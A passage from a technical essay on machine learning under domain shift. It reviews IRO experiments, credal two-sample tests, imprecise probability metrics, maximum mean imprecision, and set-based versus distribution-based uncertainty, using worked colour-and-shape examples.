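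They then predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using the four seasons of one year as training domains and those of the next year as test domains. The regret was 0.42 for IRO, 0.66 for worst-case training and 4.81 for average training. Infinite-task learning, an earlier method that also takes λ as an input but gives all its values equal weight in training, had a regret of 0.72.

The last experiment used coloured digits. Colour was correlated with the label in one direction in most of the ten training domains and in the opposite direction in a minority. The table gives accuracy on three test domains. Group DRO trains for the worst source domain, and IRM is the invariant risk minimisation of Arjovsky and colleagues.

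| Method | Colour as in the majority | Colour uninformative | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| Infinite-task learning | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| IRO | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

Group DRO shows the price of caution. It gained 47 points over ERM in the reversed domain and lost 42 in the majority one.

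IRO's row combines results from different settings, with λ = 0 for the first column and λ close to 1 for the other two, so it doesn't show that IRO avoids the trade-off. No single classifier could achieve these results. Colour is uninformative in an equal mixture of the first and last domains, so no classifier can average more than 75% across them, and IRO averages 83%. The results suggest that one network contains both a model that uses colour and a model that mostly ignores it, and the user has to pick the right one. A doctor can do this if they know that the new hospital resembles most of the old ones, but not if they know nothing about it. A user who chose λ = 0 in the reversed domain would presumably do about as badly as with ERM.

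Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to state their own λ, and that training takes more computation than it would for a single level of caution. λ also changes only how much weight each training domain gets. With only the two usual colour-and-shape sources, the colour classifier's combined error rises from 15% at λ = 0 to 20% at λ = 1, while the shape classifier's stays at 25%. The colour classifier has the lower error at every level of caution because neither source contains evidence that the link between colour and label could reverse.

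## Distances between sets of distributions

Total variation, MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the other distances described so far each compare one source distribution P with one target distribution Q. Even when we estimate a distance from samples, we assume that a single P and a single Q produced them. If we know only that the target lies in some credal set, we have no single Q to put into the formula.

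One fix is to choose a best guess from the set and measure the distance to that. In the colour-and-shape example, each colour and each label makes up half of the cases, so c, the share of cases in which colour matches the label, determines the joint distribution of colour and label. The total variation distance between two such distributions is the difference between their values of c. Suppose the source is some mixture of the two source domains, so its c is between 80% and 90%, and all we know about the target is that its c is between 10% and 90%.

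The best guesses are the midpoints, 85% and 50%, which are 0.35 apart, but the true distance could be anything from 0 to 0.8. Someone certain that colour matches the label in exactly half of the target cases would also get 0.35, and could conclude that the colour classifier is wrong 50% of the time in the target. With a range of 10% to 90%, we can conclude only that its error is between 10% and 90%.

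### Smallest, largest and Hausdorff distance

Let C_S and C_T be the sets of possible source and target distributions, and let d be any ordinary distance. One option is to report the smallest and the largest distance between a member of one set and a member of the other:

smallest = inf over P in C_S and Q in C_T of d(P,Q),

largest = sup over P in C_S and Q in C_T of d(P,Q).

Another is to measure how far one set extends beyond the other. For each possible target, find the nearest possible source, and keep the worst result:

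Inc(C_T, C_S) = sup over Q in C_T of [inf over P in C_S of d(P,Q)].

The Hausdorff distance is the larger of Inc(C_T, C_S) and Inc(C_S, C_T).

| Distance | Values of c compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between midpoints | 85% and 50% | 0.35 |
| Smallest | 85% and 85%, for example | 0 |
| Largest | 90% and 10% | 0.8 |
| Source beyond target, Inc(C_S, C_T) | Any source value and itself | 0 |
| Target beyond source, Inc(C_T, C_S) | 10% and 80% | 0.7 |
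| Hausdorff | 10% and 80% | 0.7 |

Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024) prove in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* that the smallest distance is zero exactly when the sets overlap, Inc is zero exactly when the first set lies inside the second, and the Hausdorff distance is zero exactly when the sets are equal.

The Hausdorff distance is the natural choice for comparing two states of knowledge, but the domains themselves can be further apart than this distance. In the example, c actually makes up 85% of the pooled source and 10% of the target, so the true distance is 0.75. The Hausdorff distance is only 0.7 because it pairs each possible target with the closest possible source.

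To limit how much any classifier's error can rise, we need the largest distance, 0.8. This isn't a proper distance, because it is usually not zero between a set and itself. If we knew only that c lies between 10% and 90% in each domain, the Hausdorff distance would be 0 and the largest distance 0.8. I think 0.8 is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model, since two domains we know equally little about may be very different.

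### Credal two-sample tests

In practice, we have to estimate these sets from samples. Chau and colleagues give the example of comparing insulin levels in Germany and China with data from several hospitals in each country. Nobody knows how well each hospital represents its country. An ordinary two-sample test needs one sample per country, so the analyst has to choose weights for pooling the hospitals, and the result can depend on those weights. Chau and colleagues instead represent each country by the credal set of all mixtures of its hospitals' distributions, then test one of four hypotheses.

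| Test | Hypothesis | What rejecting it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | One distribution belongs to a set | No mixture of the set's sources matches it |
| Inclusion | One set lies inside another | The first set contains something outside the second |
| Equality | The sets are the same | At least one set extends beyond the other |
| Plausibility | The sets overlap | No choice of weights makes the two sides agree |

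If the hypothesis of overlap is true, there are weights that make a mixture from one side equal a mixture from the other. The test first estimates those weights and then checks whether the two mixtures still differ:

1. Divide every sample into one part for estimating weights and another for testing.
2. Using the first part, find the weights λ and η that minimise the squared MMD between the two mixtures.
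3. Using the second part, draw a new sample from each mixture, by picking a source according to the weights and then an example from that source.
4. Run the usual permutation test on the two new samples.

The second step is cheap, because the squared MMD between any two mixtures is

λᵀM_XX λ − 2λᵀM_XY η + ηᵀM_YY η,

where each entry of the matrices M is the average similarity between examples from one data set and examples from another. Once we have these averages, we can try any weights without going back to the data.

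The specification test compares a single distribution with a set, so it only has to estimate η. Suppose the kernel is 1 for two cases with the same colour and label and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD between two of our distributions is then the squared difference between their values of c. For a new hospital with c = 85%, equal weights on the two sources make the squared MMD zero. For the real target, with c = 10%, the best choice puts all the weight on the 80% source. The squared MMD is then 0.7² = 0.49, so the test will reject given enough data.

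An inclusion test runs the specification test on each source in the first set and rejects inclusion if any source fails. Each test uses a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. An equality test checks inclusion in both directions.

It is difficult to decide how to divide the data between estimating the weights and running the test. The estimated weights are slightly wrong, so the two mixtures differ a little even when the hypothesis is true. With a fixed division, such as half and half, more data reduces this error but makes the test more sensitive at the same rate, so the false alarm rate never settles at the intended level. Chau and colleagues prove that the problem disappears as the data grow if the share kept for testing shrinks towards zero. They recommend setting the number of test examples to the number of estimation examples raised to the power ¾. With 11,000 examples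 per source, this rule uses 10,000 to estimate the weights and 1,000 for the test.

Their main experiments used artificial data, with credal sets built from three normal distributions in ten dimensions. To make a hypothesis false, they drew all the data on one side from heavier-tailed distributions with the same centres, or from mixtures of them, and kept the normals on the other side. They ran each test 500 times at a 5% threshold:

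- With a fixed division, three of the four tests rejected true hypotheses too often, and larger samples didn't help. The exception was the inclusion test, probably because its stricter threshold makes it cautious.
- With the recommended rule, there were slightly too many false alarms in small samples, but the rate approached 5% as the samples grew.
- The recommended rule also detected false hypotheses more often than an earlier method that reused the estimation data for testing.

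For domain generalisation, Chau and colleagues suggest using the specification test once a little data from the new domain is available, to check whether that domain is a mixture of the sources. This is useful because if the joint distribution of inputs and labels is such a mixture, the target error can't exceed the worst source error. But the test is weakest when there is little data. A failure to reject may only reflect the small sample, which is the problem that led Liu and Gandy to reverse the ordinary test. The false-alarm rate is also guaranteed only for large samples.

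The result also depends on whether the new data have labels. Without labels, a test on shape and colour would flag the real target, because shape and colour agree on 30% of its images but on 65% to 70% of the images in the sources. It would miss a target that had the same images as the sources but every label reversed. A test without labels would also flag the hospital with the watermark, even if the model did just as well there.

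### Capacities and lower probability

The Hausdorff distance requires a search over pairs of distributions. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau and colleagues instead summarise each set by a single function, called a capacity, and compare the two capacities. Their distance has the same form as an ordinary IPM, with capacities in place of probability distributions and Choquet integrals in place of expected values.

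A capacity ν gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than any event it contains. With infinitely many outcomes, there is also a continuity condition. Unlike a probability, a capacity need not be additive, so the values for an event and its opposite need not sum to 1.

The lower probability of a credal set is a capacity. For the target in the example, the lower probability that colour matches the label is 0.1, and so is the lower probability that it doesn't. These add up to 0.2, which a single probability distribution can't express because its probabilities for a match and a mismatch must add up to 1. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite, so here it is 0.9 for both a match and a mismatch.

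### The Choquet integral

For a bounded function f and a capacity ν, the Choquet integral is

∮ f dν = f_min + ∫ ν(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from f_min to f_max.

The Choquet integral of f with respect to a capacity ν is the lowest value of f plus the integral, over all higher levels t, of the capacity of the event that f is at least t. If ν is an ordinary probability distribution, the result is the expected value of f.

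Suppose the colour classifier's mistakes cost 1 when the true label is 0 and 3 when it is 1, perhaps because label 1 means a tumour. In the target, the upper probability of a cost of at least 1 is 0.9, since any mistake costs at least that much. The upper probability of a cost of 3 is 0.45, since half of the mistakes are on label 1. The Choquet integral is

1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.8.

With the lower probabilities 0.1 and 0.05, it is 0.2. These are the highest and lowest average costs under any distribution in the credal set.

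The Choquet integral of a lower probability is sometimes below every expected value in the set. For example, with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, one distribution might always give 1 and another might give 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected value of 1, and so does every mixture of them. But the lower probability of getting at least 1 is 0.5 and the lower probability of getting 2 is 0, so the Choquet integral is 0.5.

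The reason is that other distributions satisfy the same lower probabilities. One of them gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, and its expected value is 0.5. Chau and colleagues state that the integral equals the lowest expected value in the set whenever the lower probability is 2-monotonic, which means that

ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B)

for all events A and B. The lower probability in this example is 2-monotonic, so the condition isn't sufficient. The credal set must also contain every distribution that satisfies its lower probabilities, as the sets in the colour example do.

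### Integral imprecise probability metrics

For a class G of functions and two capacities ν and μ, the integral imprecise probability metric, or IIPM, is

IIPM(ν,μ) = sup over g in G of |∮ g dν − ∮ g dμ|.

If both capacities are probability distributions, the Choquet integrals are expected values and the formula gives the ordinary IPM for G. Total variation, MMD and the Wasserstein distance therefore have imprecise versions.

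For any class G, the IIPM is symmetric, is never negative and obeys the triangle inequality. To be a metric, it must also be zero only when the capacities are equal, so G must contain enough functions to distinguish any two different capacities. Chau and colleagues give the class of all bounded continuous functions as an example. Taken literally, that class makes the distance between any two different capacities infinite, because multiplying a function by an arbitrarily large constant keeps it in the class and multiplies the gap by the same constant. Restricting the functions to values between 0 and 1 keeps the distance finite and still distinguishes all different capacities. Their condition for the metric to capture convergence, that G can approximate every bounded continuous function, has the same problem and needs a similar restriction.

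The version for events is the simplest. It is the largest difference between the two lower probabilities of any one event:

sup over events A of |P̲(A) − Q̲(A)|,

where P̲ and Q̲ are the lower probabilities of the two sets. In the colour example, the lower probability of a match is 0.8 in the source and 0.1 in the target. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.7, the same as the Hausdorff distance.

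The distance over events can be smaller than the Hausdorff distance, because different credal sets can have the same lower probabilities. In the example with three outcomes, the mixtures of the two distributions form one credal set, and all distributions that satisfy the same lower probabilities form a larger one. The distance over events between these two sets is 0, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.25.

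More ignorance can also make two domains look closer. Suppose c is 85% in the source and 10% in the target, a distance of 0.75. If we then allow up to 20% of the data in each domain to come from anywhere, every lower probability except that of the certain event is multiplied by 0.8. The distance over events falls to 0.6, even though the largest possible distance between the two domains rises to 0.8. Chau and colleagues derive the same shrinkage for the Wasserstein version. The IIPM compares cautious descriptions of the two domains, which look more similar as both become vaguer. A small IIPM therefore does not guarantee that a model will work on the new domain.

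There is also no general way to estimate an IIPM from samples, because a lower probability often represents somebody's beliefs, which can't be sampled. Contamination models are an exception. If the contaminated share ε is the same in both models, the kernel version of the IIPM is (1 − ε) times the MMD, which is easy to estimate.

### Maximum mean imprecision

The same formula can measure the imprecision of a single set, by comparing its upper probability P̄ with its lower probability P̲. Chau and colleagues call this the maximum mean imprecision, or MMI. For events, it is

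MMI = sup over A of [P̄(A) − P̲(A)].

In the colour example, the largest gap is for a match, at 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the source and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the target. MMI is zero for a single known distribution, and adding members to a set never lowers it.

MMI measures how uncertain we are about a domain, not how far that domain is from another. We cannot tell from the source's MMI of 0.1 that the real target lies well outside the source set. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) addresses a similar weakness in scoring credal predictions by adding the distance between the prediction and the true label to a measure of the prediction's size. This penalises a narrow set that is far from the true label, but it requires knowing that label.

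Computing MMI from the formula means checking every event, and with K classes there are 2^K of them. Chau and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound that needs only one lower probability per class:

MMI ≤ 1 − Σ P̲(x), with the sum over the classes x.

The bound is exact for both sets in the colour example if we treat the four combinations of colour and label as the classes. In other cases, it can be twice the true value. Suppose there are three classes and three models, and each model gives probability 0 to a different class and 0.5 to each of the other two. Every class then has a lower probability of 0, so the bound is 1, but MMI is 0.5.

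When the credal set consists of the mixtures of a few known distributions, we can calculate MMI exactly instead of using the bound. For any event, one of those distributions gives the upper probability and one gives the lower. MMI is therefore the largest total variation distance between any two of them, which the previous section called the diameter. With ten models and 100 classes, this takes 45 comparisons of two lists of 100 numbers, whereas checking every event would mean checking more than 10³⁰ sets of classes.

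### What the experiments on MMI tested

Chau and colleagues tested MMI on selective classification, in which a model gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. They used ten models for each task, random forests for tabular data and neural networks for images. For each input, they averaged the ten predictions to get the answer and measured uncertainty from the credal set of those predictions. They rejected the most uncertain inputs and recorded the accuracy on the rest. If the uncertainty measure is good, accuracy should rise as they reject more inputs.

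The experiments compared MMI and its upper bound with two older measures, the entropy difference and the generalised Hartley measure. The entropy difference is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. The generalised Hartley measure, like MMI, requires working through every set of classes. The tasks used tabular obesity data (seven classes), handwritten digits (ten), and small photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten) and CIFAR-100 (100).

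MMI and its bound consistently did better than the entropy difference and almost exactly as well as the Hartley measure. On CIFAR-100, where exact MMI and the Hartley measure were considered too computationally demanding, the bound still did better than the entropy difference.

One weakness of the entropy difference is that it can stay the same when a set of distributions grows. With two classes, it is 0.53 bits whether the probability of the first class ranges from 50% to 90% or from 10% to 90%, while MMI rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Chau and colleagues say that a good measure should be higher for a larger set, but MMI doesn't always meet that standard either, since it stays the same when a set grows without increasing the largest distance between two of its members.

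These experiments test uncertainty estimates, not predictions of accuracy loss on a new domain. The test data came from the same collections as the training data, and each credal set described ten models' predictions for one input, not what a new domain might look like. None of the experiments compared the IIPM between a source and a target with a rise in error.

### Distance-based measures from 2026

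González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, use ordinary distances inside the credal set and avoid the Choquet integral. They start from the predictions that are fully certain, which give one label a probability of 1. They then define three quantities for a credal set of predictions:

- **Total uncertainty** is the distance from the set to full certainty. For each label, find the member of the set furthest from certainty about that label, then take the label for which this distance is smallest.
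- **Aleatoric uncertainty**, due to randomness in the data, is the distance from a single prediction to the nearest certain one. A set contains many predictions, so it has a range of values.
- **Epistemic uncertainty**, due to lack of knowledge, is half the largest distance between two members of the set.

With total variation, the distance from a prediction p to certainty about label y is 1 − p(y). Suppose we predict the label from colour alone, and the label matches the colour with probability c.

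| Possible values of c | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% (source) | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10% to 90% (target) | 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 |

The factor of a half keeps epistemic uncertainty from exceeding total uncertainty. Every member of the set lies at most a distance equal to the total uncertainty from one particular certain prediction, so by the triangle inequality, no two members can be more than twice that distance apart. The different kinds of uncertainty don't have to add up to the total, and in the source they don't. González-García and colleagues see this as an advantage, because older methods often define one kind of uncertainty as whatever remains after subtracting the other, which leaves it without a clear meaning.

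They criticise MMI because different credal sets can have the same upper and lower probabilities, and because it can take a lot of computation. Both criticisms apply equally to their own measure of epistemic uncertainty when the distance is total variation. Their measure is then exactly half of MMI, so it also can't distinguish sets with the same upper and lower probabilities, and computing either one by comparing pairs of models takes the same amount of computation. With another distance, such as Wasserstein, the two approaches can differ. They also cite later work by Chau that computes MMI in linear time for plausibility measures, a restricted kind of upper probability.

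In their experiments, the new measures were competitive with existing ones and took little computation. Like the tests of MMI, these experiments assessed how well a measure describes uncertain predictions.

### Where the sets come from

All these calculations start with two sets, and in the colour example we assumed the target's range of 10% to 90%. If we had assumed 70% to 90%, the Hausdorff distance would have been 0.1. A distance between sets is only as informative as the sets, and in domain generalisation we have no target data for building the target set.

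Using all mixtures of the available sources to describe an unseen target defeats the purpose of measuring a distance. The source set and the target set are then the same, so the Hausdorff distance between them is zero whatever the real target is. The usual defence is that mixtures are a principled choice. Chau and colleagues draw on philosophers who argue that someone with several conflicting sources, and no reason to prefer one, should allow any weighting of them. This is a reasonable way to describe what we know about the sources.

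New evidence can enlarge a credal set built from mixtures but never shrink it, as the paper on credal tests acknowledges, although more evidence normally reduces uncertainty. One unusual source can widen the set considerably. If we found a third source in which colour matches the label 10% of the time, the source range would widen from 80–90% to 10–90%. MMI for the source would rise from 0.1 to 0.8, and the Hausdorff distance to the target set would fall from 0.7 to 0.

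Chau and colleagues recommend using judgement, along with methods for detecting outlying distributions, to decide which sources to include, and being wary of sources with very few examples. That makes sense if the unusual source is a faulty data set. But the reversed source in this example is the only evidence that colour is unreliable, and without it training would produce the colour classifier again. I don't find it paradoxical that the set grows here, because we have learned that domains vary more than we thought, so we should be less sure about the next one.

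### A distribution over distributions instead

A Bayesian would object that we don't need sets, because we could get more useful answers by putting a probability distribution on c itself. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 90% in the target, the expected distance from a source with c = 85% is 0.35, and there is a 31% chance that the distance is more than 0.5. With a credal set, we can only say that the distance is between 0 and 0.75.

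But these extra answers come from the assumption that all values of c are equally likely. Someone who has studied hundreds of hospitals and found every value of c equally common would use the same uniform distribution as someone who knows nothing. "Equally likely" also depends on whether we describe the target by c or by the odds of a match, c/(1 − c), and nothing we know about the target favours either description. If we spread the probability evenly over the odds instead of over c, the chance that the distance is more than 0.5 falls from 31% to 5%.

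This is a good argument against inventing a distribution, but it is weaker when there are many past domains from which to estimate one. With 243 camera traps, we can measure the share of traps on which a model fails, and a credal set of all mixtures of the traps' distributions would discard that information.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two approaches in practice. Earlier comparisons had often used different models for each, so it was unclear whether the representation or the model caused the difference. They represented the same collection of predictions in both ways. The distribution-based version gave every prediction equal probability. The set-based version used the credal set of all distributions that keep each class's probability between the lowest and highest values the predictions gave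 it.

The study applied three measures of uncertainty to each version, and those for credal sets included MMI. It covered 14 benchmarks and six kinds of model, with ten runs of each configuration. Neither representation was better under every measure, and measures applied to the same representation could behave very differently. The choice of representation mattered more for detecting images from another data set than for selective classification.

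The comparison isn't perfectly even, because limits on each class's probability can allow distributions that no mixture of the predictions would give. In the example with three outcomes, they allow the distribution that gives 0 or 1 with equal chance. Still, the results suggest that replacing a distribution with a credal set doesn't by itself improve uncertainty estimates. Of these tests, the detection task is closest to a change of domain, but detecting unfamiliar data is different from predicting the harm it does, and in *CURE-OOD* the two were almost unrelated.
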